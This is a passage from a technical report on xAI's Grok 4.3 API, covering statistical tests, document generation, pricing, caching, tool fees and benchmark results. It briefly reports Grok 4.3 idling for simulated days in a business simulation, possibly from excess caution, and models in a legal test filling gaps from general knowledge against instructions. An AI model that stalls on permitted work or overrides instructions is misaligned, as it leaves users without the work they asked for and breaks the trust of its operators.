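2. The squared distances from each group's average add up to 29 in group A and 20 in group B.
3. The combined total of 49, divided by 6, gives a pooled variance of 8.17. The 6 is the number of degrees of freedom: eight values minus the two averages estimated from them.
4. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is √(8.17 × (1/4 + 1/4)) = 2.02.
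5. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives *t* = 3.5 / 2.02 = 1.73.
6. With 6 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.134.

If the two populations had the same average, random variation would produce a *t* at least this far from zero about 13% of the time. Researchers commonly require less than 5%, so these data don't establish a difference. With only four values in each group, they don't show that the groups are the same either.

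A model that tried this without code could make a mistake at any step, and the *p*-value is especially hard to calculate by hand. SciPy's `ttest_ind` function does all six steps.

#### When the model chooses the wrong test

SciPy has a similar function, `ttest_rel`, for values that come in pairs, such as the same four patients before and after treatment. It runs on these numbers without an error message, but gives a very different result:

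| | Separate groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `ttest_ind` | `ttest_rel` |
| What it compares | The two averages | The difference within each pair: 3, 3, 4 and 4 |
| *t* | 1.73 | 12.1 |
| Degrees of freedom | 6 | 3 |
| *p*-value | 0.134 | 0.001 |
| Usual conclusion | No clear difference | A clear difference |

Both calculations are correct, but they test different things. xAI's prompt refers to "two groups" and doesn't mention pairs, so the test for separate groups is the natural choice. If the model used the paired test, the user would get a conclusion that looked precise and certain but was wrong.

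The mistake is also tempting because both lists have four values in ascending order, so the differences within the pairs are almost equal. If someone had sorted the lists, the pairing would be meaningless.

#### Other choices that affect the answer

Several of xAI's other sample prompts also leave something open:

| Sample prompt | What the model has to decide | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Sharpe ratio of four returns | Whether to divide by 3 or 4 when measuring their spread | 0.76 or 0.88 |
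| Find the 100th Fibonacci number | Whether the sequence starts with 0 or 1 | 218,922,995,834,555,169,026 or 354,224,848,179,261,915,075 |
| Solve dy/dx = x² + y numerically, with y(0) = 1 | Which method and step size to use | At x = 1, ten steps of the simplest method give 2.94, but the exact value is 3.15 |

The Sharpe ratio measures an investment's return above a risk-free rate, relative to how much its returns vary. NumPy's standard deviation function divides by 4 here by default, while Pandas' divides by 3, so the answer could depend on which library the model uses.

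The sales forecast is also very uncertain. 145,000 is the correct result of the regression, but the data cover only four uneven quarters. The standard 95% prediction interval runs from about −44,000 to 334,000, which makes the forecast almost useless, and a reader who sees only the 145,000 figure can't tell this.

A developer can reduce such errors by naming the method in the prompt, or by asking the model to state its method and assumptions. For important results, the developer should also request the code's output, which xAI leaves out by default, and compare it with the model's written answer.

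### Documents in Grok's apps

VentureBeat's launch article, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, gave three examples of documents that early users had made with Grok 4.3:

- a spreadsheet with several sheets and working formulas, for calculating combat damage in the game *Old School RuneScape*, which took the model 6 minutes and 22 seconds
- a 12-page PDF report on SpaceX's products, with logos, images and tables
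- a nine-slide PowerPoint deck

VentureBeat didn't specify whether these users worked in Grok's apps or through the API. The same article describes the model's output as text.

The examples probably came from the apps. The software vendor remio lists PDF and PowerPoint output among the new features of the April beta, which was open only to app subscribers.

xAI's *Skills in web, iOS, and Android* (2026), published on 18 May, gives a clearer account. A Skill is a saved set of instructions for a type of task, which Grok can reuse in any conversation. Every Grok account came with four Skills for documents:

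| Skill | What xAI says it can do |
|---|---|
| Word documents | Create and edit files with headings, tables and consistent styles |
| Presentations | Build slide decks with speaker notes |
| Spreadsheets | Create formatted sheets with formulas, and analyse data |
| PDFs | Create, merge and split files, and extract their contents |

A fifth Skill helped users write their own Skills. xAI announced that Skills were "live now on Grok 4.3 across grok.com, iOS, and Android" but didn't mention the API.

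xAI calls the files "production-ready" but published no tests of their quality. Tremendous' *Grok Skills generate pitch decks spreadsheets and more with AI* (2026) gives one user's impressions. The reviewer found Skills great for spreadsheets but weak for pitch decks, and complained that the slides in Grok's own example deck had far too much text.

xAI has since added other ways to make documents. SpaceXAI's *Grok for Google Workspace* is the July listing for an add-on that drafts text, builds spreadsheets and creates slides inside Google's editors. Grok Bot, which xAI released on 11 August, works on its own cloud computer. According to xAI's *Files and results*, users can ask it for documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, and it can save them to Google Drive or attach them to an email draft. These are separate products, so a developer doesn't get their features by sending a request to `grok-4.3`.

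### Can an API request return a finished file?

xAI's documentation describes no way for an API request to return a finished Word document, PowerPoint deck, Excel spreadsheet or PDF. Several parts of it point the same way:

- xAI's list of built-in tools, updated on 10 October 2026, has no document tool.
- The usage record in the Responses API counts seven kinds of built-in tool call, none of which is for creating documents. The counter `document_search_calls` is for searches.
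- xAI's changelog doesn't mention Skills or a document tool. It describes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 as having "text-only output", so moving to a newer model wouldn't help.

An undocumented feature could still exist, but a developer would be unwise to build a product on one.

A file would most likely come from the code tool, since Python can create all these formats. The difficulty is getting the file out of the sandbox. Docs.rs' *tools.rs*, part of an outside developer's code library for the API, lists two types of output from the code tool: a text log and the web address of an image. A chart might therefore come back as an image, but the library lists no output type for a PDF or a spreadsheet. The library dates from February 2026, so xAI may have changed the output format since.

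xAI's guide to code execution gives no instructions for saving or sharing files that a program creates, although xAI's documentation covers this for images. *Image Generation Tool* explains that each finished picture arrives in the response as base64, which represents a file's contents as text, and includes code for saving the picture to the developer's computer. Developers who use xAI's separate image endpoint can also save the result in their file storage and give it a public link.

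The model can write text-only files, such as CSV tables, web pages and Markdown documents, directly in its answer. The developer's program then only has to save the text under a suitable name. Excel can open a CSV table, but the table won't have any formatting.

In principle, a developer could also get a small PDF out of the sandbox as text. Matplotlib can create a PDF, and Python code can print it in base64. The developer would then request the code's output and decode it into a file. xAI doesn't document this method, and a limit on the length of the output could break it. Taking the text from the tool's output is safer than taking it from the model's answer, because the model could easily get a character wrong while copying thousands of them.

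#### A possible exception on Oracle's cloud

Oracle's *Code Interpreter* describes a sandbox that Oracle runs. Models can save files there for the developer to download, but the sandbox deletes its contents after 20 minutes without activity. Oracle's examples use two other xAI models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, so a developer should check whether the sandbox works with Grok 4.3.

Oracle has also offered xAI's own code tool since 29 May (Oracle, *Add xAI Tools to OCI Responses API*, 2026). That tool and Oracle's are both named `code_interpreter`, so they are easy to confuse. Oracle's sandbox requires a `container` setting in the request.

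### How a developer can produce documents

Some rival APIs can return documents directly. For example, Spring (2026) lists Anthropic's ready-made Skills for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and PDF files. With Grok 4.3, the developer has to supply the part that builds the file.

#### Structured data and a template

For documents that always have the same layout, such as invoices, the model can provide the contents while the developer's program does the formatting. Grok has supported structured outputs since December 2024. The developer defines a set of fields, and the model fills them in using JSON, a text format with labelled values. An invoice might look like this:

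```json
{
  "customer": "Hill Farm Ltd",
  "items": [
    {
      "description": "Seed potatoes, 25 kg",
      "quantity": 4,
      "unit_price": 18.50
    }
  ],
  "tax_rate": 0.20
}
```

The developer's program puts these values into a Word or Excel template, so every invoice has the same design. The program can also calculate the totals ($74.00 for the potatoes, $14.80 in tax and $88.80 altogether), so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

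*From Prompts to Real Files*, Chen's guide for developers, recommends this approach for Google's Gemini API, which Chen says doesn't return downloadable documents either. The fields guarantee the data's form but not its accuracy, so the model could still enter the wrong price.

#### Code that the developer runs

A template is less useful when every document needs a different layout. In that case, the developer can ask Grok for a Python script that creates the document and run it outside xAI's servers. Chen describes four steps:

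1. Ask the model for a script, without turning on its code tool.
2. Extract the script from the answer.
3. Run it in a sandbox that the developer controls.
4. Copy the finished file out of the sandbox.

Chen's example uses Claude, but the method works with any model that writes good Python. The developer chooses the libraries, memory and time limit, and can rerun the script if it fails.

The script needs an isolated sandbox because a mistake or harmful command in it might delete files or read passwords on an ordinary company server. Chen also warns developers to check a file's name before saving it, since a name that includes a folder path could overwrite another file.

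A developer can combine this method with a custom Skill from the Grok app. InfoQ suggests reusing a Skill's instructions in the API's system prompt. These could include a company's rules for fonts, headings and chart colours. The instructions would affect the script, but they wouldn't let the API return the file.

#### A document tool

When a report is the last step of a longer task, giving the model a document tool is often easier. The developer could define a client-side function called `create_report` that takes a title, some text and a table. Grok could search the web, calculate the figures with Python and then call `create_report`. The developer's program builds the PDF and sends back a short message such as "Report saved", so the file never enters the context window.

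The model can't see the finished pages unless the program sends them back as images, so the program or a person should check the layout for problems such as a table running off the edge of a page.

A developer who doesn't want to write this function can connect to another company's tool through MCP. Carbone's *Grok* (2026) describes one that creates PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from templates. It covers using the tool with Grok and with Grok Build, xAI's coding program, but doesn't mention Grok 4.3 in the API. The connection should work there too, since the API accepts other companies' MCP servers. If Carbone hosts the server, the developer has to trust both xAI and Carbone with the document's contents.

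## What a request costs

xAI charges for the tokens the model processes and for most of the built-in tools it uses. Files and collections kept on xAI's servers add a daily storage charge, even if nobody searches them.

### Token rates

Input tokens are everything the model reads, and output tokens make up the answer. A cached token is an input token that xAI's servers have already processed and can reuse.

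xAI lists these rates for Grok 4.3, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Prompt below 200,000 tokens | Prompt of 200,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output and reasoning | $2.50 | $5.00 |

The higher rates apply to every token in the request, including the first 200,000. A prompt of 199,999 uncached tokens costs $0.25, and one more token raises the price to $0.50, so a developer whose prompts are slightly over the threshold can halve the token charges by trimming the prompts. Cached tokens also count towards the threshold, according to xAI's *Usage & Pricing*.

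### Why tool use adds so many input tokens

Each time the model continues after a tool call, it reads the whole conversation again. The `prompt_tokens` figure in the xAI SDK is the total input from all these readings, so it can be several times the length of the conversation.

Suppose a request starts with 2,000 tokens, and each turn adds 5,000 tokens of tool calls and results. The model takes three turns and then answers:

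| Model run | Tokens read | Tokens also read in the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2,000 | 0 |
| Second turn | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Third turn | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| Answer | 17,000 | 12,000 |
| **Total** | **38,000** | **21,000** |

The conversation is only 17,000 tokens long when the model starts its answer, but the developer pays for 38,000 input tokens. For a request that starts with *a* tokens and adds *b* tokens in each of *n* turns, the total is:

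prompt tokens = (*n* + 1)*a* + *bn*(*n* + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Six turns use 119,000 tokens in total, about three times as many as three turns.

Caching offsets much of this cost because xAI's servers can reuse the repeated tokens. If they reuse all of them, the input costs 2.5 cents instead of 4.8 for three turns, and 5.7 cents instead of 14.9 for six.

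#### Getting more from the cache

xAI caches prompts automatically, but xAI's *Prompt Caching* warns that its servers can discard cached material at any time. A later request may also reach a different server, which doesn't have the material. To make this less likely, a developer can set `prompt_cache_key` in the Responses API to the same value for every request in a conversation. The xAI SDK uses `x-grok-conv-id` for the same purpose.

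The cache matches a prompt from the beginning and stops at the first difference. If a program edits, removes or reorders an earlier message, the model must reprocess everything after that point at the full rate. Putting fixed instructions first and changing details last lets the cache match more of the prompt. A system prompt that opens with the current time would probably prevent most caching between requests.

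xAI says missing reasoning content is the main cause of cache misses with reasoning models. A developer can avoid this by continuing a stored conversation or sending back the encrypted reasoning.

Cached tokens are cheaper, but xAI still counts them in full towards the limit on tokens per minute.

### The bill for the Tesla example

xAI published token counts for its sample run on Tesla's filings. An earlier model did the work, so the table shows what the same tokens and searches would cost at Grok 4.3's current rates:

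| | Quantity | At the lower rates | At the higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 205,747 tokens | $0.257 | $0.514 |
| Cached input | 177,518 tokens | $0.036 | $0.071 |
| Reasoning | 3,352 tokens | $0.008 | $0.017 |
| Answer | 1,306 tokens | $0.003 | $0.007 |
| Collection searches | 13 | $0.033 | $0.033 |
| **Total** | | **$0.34** | **$0.64** |

Grok 4.3 might search more or less often than the earlier model, which would change the bill.

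At the lower rates, uncached input accounts for about three-quarters of the total and reasoning for only 2.5%, so lowering the reasoning setting would save little directly. Fewer searches, or fewer passages per search, would save much more.

The same run would cost about $0.56 on Grok 4.7, which has higher token rates.

#### Which rates apply?

The 383,265 prompt tokens in this example exceed the 200,000 threshold, but they are the sum of several model runs. The total cost depends on whether xAI applies the threshold to each run or to the sum.

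xAI's documentation doesn't settle this. xAI applies the higher rates once a request's "prompt" reaches the threshold, but uses "request" for two different things. A developer's single request contains many "inference requests", one for each time the model runs.

The name "long context pricing" suggests that the threshold applies to each run, since the context is what the model reads at one time. xAI also says the higher rates apply to requests that "exceed the 200K context window". But xAI also refers to "total prompt tokens", and the xAI SDK reports the sum as `prompt_tokens`. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.3 (batch)* mentions "200k total tokens", which does little to settle the question.

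If the threshold applies to each run, the Tesla example almost certainly stays below it. Judging by the reasoning counts in the log, the model probably ran nine times, and it had requested 72 passages by the last run. If the passages were similar in length and made up nearly all the input, the model read about 77,000 tokens in that run. Below the threshold, the bill would be $0.34, which is the more likely figure.

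A developer can test this with a request that uses more than 200,000 prompt tokens in total but far fewer than that in each run. The cost xAI returns with the response will match only one of the two calculations.

#### How well caching worked

xAI presents the 177,518 cached tokens as a sign of efficiency. They did save money, since the bill at the lower rates would have been $0.52 without them. But they made up only 46% of the input. By the same rough estimate of nine runs, perfect caching would have covered about 80% and brought the bill down to $0.20.

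### Tool fees

The current fees are:

| Tool | Current fee |
|---|---|
| Web search, including image search | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| X search | Charged per post and profile |
| Code execution | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search of attached files | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Collections search | $2.50 per 1,000 calls |
| Examining images and videos found by search | Tokens only |
| Remote MCP tools | Tokens only |
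| Image generation | xAI's image rates |

Page visits count as web search calls, so one search and two opened pages cost 1.5 cents. The text from those pages also adds input tokens. At the lower rate, 4,000 uncached input tokens cost as much as one web search call, so a long page can add more in token charges than in call fees.

xAI lists no fee for calls to client-side functions, though their descriptions and results use tokens. The same goes for MCP tools, but the company that runs the MCP server may charge for its own service.

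#### What has changed since launch

Apart from the new way of charging for X search, the main change is that xAI has halved its fee for attachment searches, from $10 to $5 per 1,000. The old fee comes from an undated listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, which has the same token rates as Grok 4.3. The listing prices X search by the call, so it reflects the rules before 21 September 2026. Its fees for web search, code execution and collections search match today's.

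xAI's changelog doesn't record the cut for attachments, so its date is unclear. A customer who buys through Amazon should check which fee applies.

A report of a much broader price cut is probably a year out of date. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter published on 29 November, reported that tool prices had fallen by as much as 50%, to no more than $5 per 1,000 successful calls, and that the tools now supported Grok 4.1 Fast. xAI's changelog for 19 November 2025 lists both changes with the same figures.

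The changelog was last updated two weeks before the newsletter, so it could be missing a new price cut. But Grok 4.1 Fast is no longer on xAI's price list, and it would be odd for xAI to announce support for it now. The newsletter's report isn't a good enough reason for developers to lower their budgets.

### Storage fees

xAI charges $0.025 per GiB per day for stored files and $0.10 for collections. A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte. Keeping 10 GiB for 30 days costs $7.50 as files or $30 as a collection. Downloads cost $0.20 per GiB from either.

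Collections cost more to store than attached files, but each search costs a quarter of a cent less. For 1 GiB of documents, a collection becomes cheaper at about 30 searches a day. xAI doesn't explain whether files in a collection also incur the file storage fee. If they do, the break-even point rises to 40 searches a day.

Storing a small set of documents costs little, about a tenth of a cent per day for 10 MiB. But the cost of keeping old test files can add up, so a developer may want to delete them or set them to expire.

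### Checking the cost of each request

Since 30 April 2026, the day Grok 4.3 came out, every response has included its exact cost in a field called `cost_in_usd_ticks`, so developers don't have to calculate it from the token counts. According to xAI's *Cost Tracking*, the figure covers all the tokens and tool calls in the loop, after discounts.

One dollar equals 10 billion ticks. The Tesla example would cost about 3.37 billion ticks at the lower rates and 6.41 billion at the higher ones. The xAI SDK also gives the cost in dollars as `cost_usd`.

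The field gives the cost of one request, excluding storage fees. A program has to add up the requests itself to get the total for a conversation, or for a task that pauses for a client-side function.

In streaming mode, the xAI SDK updates the cost as the request runs, while the Responses API returns it only at the end. Vercel's SDK doesn't pass on the cost field.

The sample Grok 4.3 response in xAI's *Priority Processing* can't be used to check these calculations. It lists 42 input tokens, 156 output tokens and a cost of 37,756,000 ticks, or about $0.0038. At Grok 4.3's rates, those tokens cost about $0.0009, even with the priority surcharge. The guide to cost tracking shows the same number of ticks, so the figure is probably a placeholder.

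### Batch and priority rates

A developer who can wait for an answer can send requests through the Batch API, which processes them in the background. xAI takes 20% off all of Grok 4.3's token rates for batch requests, but offers no batch discount on Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7.

Most batches finish within 24 hours, and their requests don't count towards the rate limits. Built-in tools work as usual, but client-side functions are awkward because the developer has to run each one and submit its result in a new batch request. The Batch API suits work that can wait, such as a nightly report based on web searches, but not live customer chat.

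With priority processing, xAI schedules a request ahead of ordinary traffic and charges twice the usual token rates. xAI added this option on 15 June, six weeks after Grok 4.3 came out. A developer asks for it by setting `service_tier` to `priority`. If no priority capacity is available, xAI handles the request normally and charges the normal rates. The response shows which service the request received.

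Priority makes the model start sooner and write faster. xAI doesn't claim that it speeds up the tools, so a request that spends most of its time waiting for searches may gain little.

The discount and the surcharge apply to tokens, and xAI mentions no change to tool fees. On that basis, the Tesla example would cost:

| Type of processing | At the lower rates | At the higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $0.28 | $0.52 |
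| Standard | $0.34 | $0.64 |
| Priority | $0.64 | $1.25 |

xAI also charges 10% more for requests that must run in the United States, but this service currently covers only Grok 4.6 and 4.7.

### The fee for blocked requests

xAI charges a $0.05 fee for a Responses API request if its system finds, before the model starts writing, that the request breaks the usage guidelines. If the model has already generated text, xAI charges for that text as usual.

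Each blocked request costs five cents, as much as ten web searches, so a public app could lose money to users who repeatedly send forbidden requests. The developer can record which users trigger the fee and limit their access. Since 25 September, developers have also been able to include a `safety_identifier` for each user, which lets xAI attribute a violation to that user instead of the developer's API key.

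### Limiting the total

xAI documents no setting that caps a single request at a dollar amount. The `max_turns` and `max_output_tokens` settings restrict the work, but neither directly limits how much the model reads.

The firmest limit applies to the whole account. Most customers buy credits in advance, and xAI's *Manage Billing* says that xAI rejects further requests when the credits run out. This protects the developer from a large bill but also stops the app.

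A developer can turn on automatic top-ups to avoid an interruption, and can choose their size, the balance that triggers them and a monthly maximum. xAI allows five top-ups in 24 hours. A faulty program could therefore trigger at most $125 of top-ups in a day if each is the minimum of $25. It could trigger $2,500 if each is $500, unless the monthly maximum is lower.

Large customers can arrange to pay by monthly invoice instead. They set a limit on the invoiced amount, $0 by default, and can change it from a program through xAI's *Management API*. xAI always uses prepaid credits first, and the limit doesn't apply to them. A company with $5,000 in credits and a $1,000 invoice limit could therefore spend $6,000.

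A developer can also give each app its own API key and restrict the key to certain models. According to xAI, each key can have limits on requests per second, requests per minute and tokens per minute. These limits slow spending but don't cap the total. A key limited to 100,000 tokens a minute could still use 144 million tokens a day, which would cost $180 at the lower input rate, before any tool fees.

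The developer's program can enforce a daily budget by adding up `cost_in_usd_ticks`. It should leave room for requests that are still running, because their costs aren't in the total yet.

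## How well Grok 4.3 does work that needs tools

At release, Grok 4.3 scored well in tests of customer support and office work but did badly in a long business simulation. The evaluators supplied the tools for these tests, so the results are little evidence of how well xAI's own web search, code tool and file search work.

A test of a model with tools can measure three things. For the airline assistant, they would be:

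- skill at calling tools: whether the model calls `get_booking` with the right booking number
- the quality of the tools: whether web search returns tonight's forecast for Chicago
- success at the whole task: whether the passenger gets a correct answer

A wrong answer to the passenger could come from the model or from the search, and a score for the whole task can't show which one caused it.

### Skill at calling tools

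The most direct evidence comes from τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support for a phone company. The model plays the support agent and must fix a fault by calling the right functions and guiding a simulated customer through some of the steps. Grok 4.3 scored 98%, five points more than Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). The test supplies its own functions, so the result is most relevant to client-side tools.

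However, the test had become too easy to separate good models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) reported that the older and cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast had already scored 100%, and Artificial Analysis verified that score. xAI also reported that Grok 4.1 Fast scored 72% on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling benchmark, but neither score applies to Grok 4.3.

On 16 June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom test with τ³-Bench Banking, in which the agent also has to find information in a large collection of bank documents. Grok 4.5 had the best score in July, at 33%. The firm's announcements don't give a banking score for Grok 4.3, but a model that scores 98% on the telecom test could still fail at much real support work.

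#### The effect of the reasoning setting

Turning reasoning off seems to make tool calling much worse. Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis' data from 8 May, reports a score of 65.8% on the telecom test without reasoning. The copy contains errors, including a score of 658% on another test, so the exact figure is doubtful. Developers who want to save money by setting `reasoning_effort` to `none` should first check that the model still calls the right functions.

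The default setting, `low`, may also give worse results than the published ones. Vals AI, another evaluation firm, tested Grok 4.3 at `high`, as did Artificial Analysis in the June version of its main index.

### Success at whole tasks

#### Office work

GDPval-AA tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and financial analysis. Each model can browse the web and run commands in a sandbox using Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' software for running agents. A language model then compares two models' work on the same task without being told which model produced which.

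The results become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points below another's, its expected share of wins is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Grok 4.3 had a rating of 1500 at launch, 321 points above Grok 4.20 and 276 below GPT-5.5, which led at the time. By the rating formula, it should win about 86% of comparisons with Grok 4.20 and 17% of those with GPT-5.5. It also rated above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

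This was Grok 4.3's largest gain on any single test in the launch results. The tasks call for finished files, so the rating is evidence that Grok 4.3 can write programs that create them. But Artificial Analysis' sandbox lets the evaluator collect the files, and xAI's documentation doesn't describe a way to collect files from its own sandbox.

#### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, got a very different result. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The final score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

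Andon Labs called Grok 4.3 a "big regression" and said it had "narcolepsy problems", according to VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*. The model stayed idle for several simulated days when it should have acted. VentureBeat doesn't give the score, so the size of the regression is unclear.

VentureBeat suggested that constant reasoning might make the model too cautious to act. Neither VentureBeat nor Andon Labs, as quoted there, tested this. Repeating the simulation at each reasoning setting would be a simple test.

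Both results can be right, because the tests differ greatly in length. Petersson (2026), co-founder of Andon Labs, said in the talk *Vending-Bench* that a run takes about 2,000 turns. GDPval-AA stopped at 100 turns when Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.3. A Vending-Bench run also spans many millions of tokens, so Grok 4.3 can't fit the whole history in its context window.

Most requests that use xAI's built-in tools are far shorter than either test, since xAI suggests 10 or more turns even for deep research. The idleness matters more for an agent meant to work unattended for days. Its developer could have the program alert a person when the model has taken no action for a while.

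### Results that say little about tools

#### Law, finance and mathematics

VentureBeat reported that in Vals AI's launch results, Grok 4.3 ranked first on CaseLaw v2, a legal test, with 79.3%, about 25 points above Grok 4.20. It also ranked first on CorpFin, a private finance test, but scored only 11% on ProofBench, which contains difficult mathematics.

CaseLaw v2 measures reasoning about court decisions and the analysis of legal documents. Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) reports that models commonly found only part of the relevant text and filled in the rest from general knowledge, despite instructions not to. A good score therefore suggests that Grok 4.3 can use a contract or judgment once it has the text, but it doesn't show that collections search would find the right passage.

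The lead was also narrow for this test. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% when Vals AI introduced CaseLaw v2 in August 2025, 1.2 points less than Grok 4.3 scored eight months later.

Vals AI's current page for Grok 4.3 no longer shows the model in first place on any test. The page lists 32nd out of 151 models on LegalBench, another legal test, as the model's best result, though its table also includes a 22nd place out of 138. A developer who chose Grok 4.3 for legal work in May because it ranked first should compare it with newer models.

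#### Knowledge and hallucination

AA-Omniscience tests how well models answer factual questions without tools. The model can decline to answer, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Grok 4.3's accuracy was 8 points higher than Grok 4.20's, but its hallucination rate was also 8 points higher.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives figures that allow a comparison with Grok 4.5. Out of 100 questions, they work out roughly as follows:

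| | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Declined | 49 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 54% |

Grok 4.5 answers more questions correctly than Grok 4.3, but it also gives more wrong answers because it declines less often. In an app without search, Grok 4.3's tendency to decline could be more useful.

The advantage may disappear when the model can search. Artificial Analysis has observed that a model given search results tends to always answer, so developers can't assume that Grok 4.3 will decline half the time when a search finds nothing useful.

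### The quality of xAI's own tools

The best-known figures for xAI's tools date from November 2025, when xAI compared Grok 4.1 Fast with three rivals on search tasks:

| Test | Grok 4.1 Fast with xAI's tools | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-Eval | 63.9 | 45.5 | 41.2 | 55.9 |
| FRAMES | 87.6 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| X Browse | 56.3 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

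xAI called its search agents "state-of-the-art" on such tests, although Gemini 3 Pro led on FRAMES. By xAI's figures, Grok 4.1 Fast was also cheaper than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three.

Grok 4.3's widest lead is on X Browse, an internal xAI test of multi-step searches on X. xAI doesn't explain what access the other models had to X. If they could only search the web, the test would mostly have measured access to posts.

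As in xAI's later test of file search, the model and the tools changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

#### What a change of search tool can do

Artificial Analysis' Search Index avoids this problem by using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning in every run and changing only the search tool. The index averages the scores from three sets of questions: 900 research tasks, 600 factual questions and 200 hard-to-find facts.

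Without search, the model scored 33. When Artificial Analysis launched the index on 18 August 2026, the same model's scores with search ranged from 65 with Brave's tool to 75 with the best version of Parallel's. By 27 November, the range on the leaderboard was 68 to 86.

Better search results can also lower the total cost of a task. Parallel's advanced search cost slightly more per task than its basic version ($0.048 against $0.045), but the model read and wrote about half as many tokens with the advanced version, so the total cost per task fell from $0.11 to $0.084. The same could apply to xAI's web search, where page text often costs more than the tool calls.

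Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's built-in web search among the tools it tested, but not xAI's. The test uses an OpenAI model, which works with OpenAI's search tool. xAI offers its built-in search with its own models, so a fair test of it would have to use Grok throughout.

### Comparing Grok 4.3 with newer models

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Grok 4.3 scored 53 at launch, four points above Grok 4.20 and just above Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the firm has changed the index several times since, and scores from different versions aren't comparable:

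| Version | Date | Grok 4.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.1 | At launch, 30 April | 53 | Grok 4.20: 49 |
| 4.1 | From 16 June | 38 | Grok 4.5: 54, Grok 4.6: 61, Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| 4.3 | From 7 September | Not listed | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| 5.0.1 | Autumn | No score | Grok 4.6: 31, Grok 4.7: 35 |

Grok 4.3's score of 38 follows from each of two later announcements. In July, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.5 at 54, 16 points above Grok 4.3. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61, 23 points above Grok 4.3.

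Grok 4.3 itself didn't necessarily get worse between April and June. Version 4.1 gave more weight to long agent tasks and dropped the telecom test and IFBench, two tests on which Grok 4.3 had been among the leaders. IFBench measures how precisely a model follows instructions, and Grok 4.3 had scored 81% on it.

The same score can mean something quite different in another version. The two best models in September scored 53, the same as Grok 4.3 in April, but Artificial Analysis had made the tests much harder by then. Grok 4.7's score of 35 doesn't mean it is weaker than Grok 4.3, because it beat Grok 4.6 on version 5.0.1, and Grok 4.6 had beaten Grok 4.3 by 23 points on version 4.1.

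Grok 4.3's launch rating of 1500 on GDPval-AA can't be compared with Grok 4.5's 1543, because Artificial Analysis changed the scale in June. It set human performance at 1000, brought in several judge models and raised the turn limit to 250. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 1776 to 1531 when the scale changed.

#### Grok 4.7 and its rivals

xAI published these results with Grok 4.7 in September, in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026):

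| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1: long office projects | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: long tasks at a command line | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark: legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in all three and led in legal work. The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis ran the test. Artificial Analysis also measured 52.0% for Fable 5.1, about six points less than in xAI's table, so small gaps between models may come from how each firm ran the test.

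Competing models have improved again since September. In a recent Artificial Analysis ranking for AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5.2 at its high setting scores 1,676 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 1,672, with ten entries above them. On the full index, Grok 4.7 scores 35, below the median of 43 that Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives for models in the same price group.

These tests don't use xAI's built-in tools either. In AA-Briefcase, for example, the model works in Artificial Analysis' sandbox without internet access. The tests are better evidence of how well Grok 4.3 works with tools a developer supplies than of how well it works with xAI's search.

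#### Where Grok 4.3 still has an advantage

In June, Grok 4.3 at `high` spent 1.5 minutes writing per index task, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. These times exclude waiting for tools, so Grok's speed advantage would be smaller on a request with many slow searches.

Grok 4.3 also starts answering sooner than Grok 4.7. At their default settings, Grok 4.3 (`low`) starts after about 8 seconds and Grok 4.7 (`high`) after about 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*. At `high`, Grok 4.3 takes about 18 seconds.

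Artificial Analysis now labels Grok 4.3 as deprecated, which means that the firm measures the model's speed less often. The label is unrelated to whether xAI will retire the model.

### How to test the built-in tools separately

A test that isolates xAI's web search would give Grok 4.3 the same questions several times and change only the tools:

| Run | Tools | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | What the model already knows |
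| 2 | xAI's `web_search` | The gain from xAI's search |
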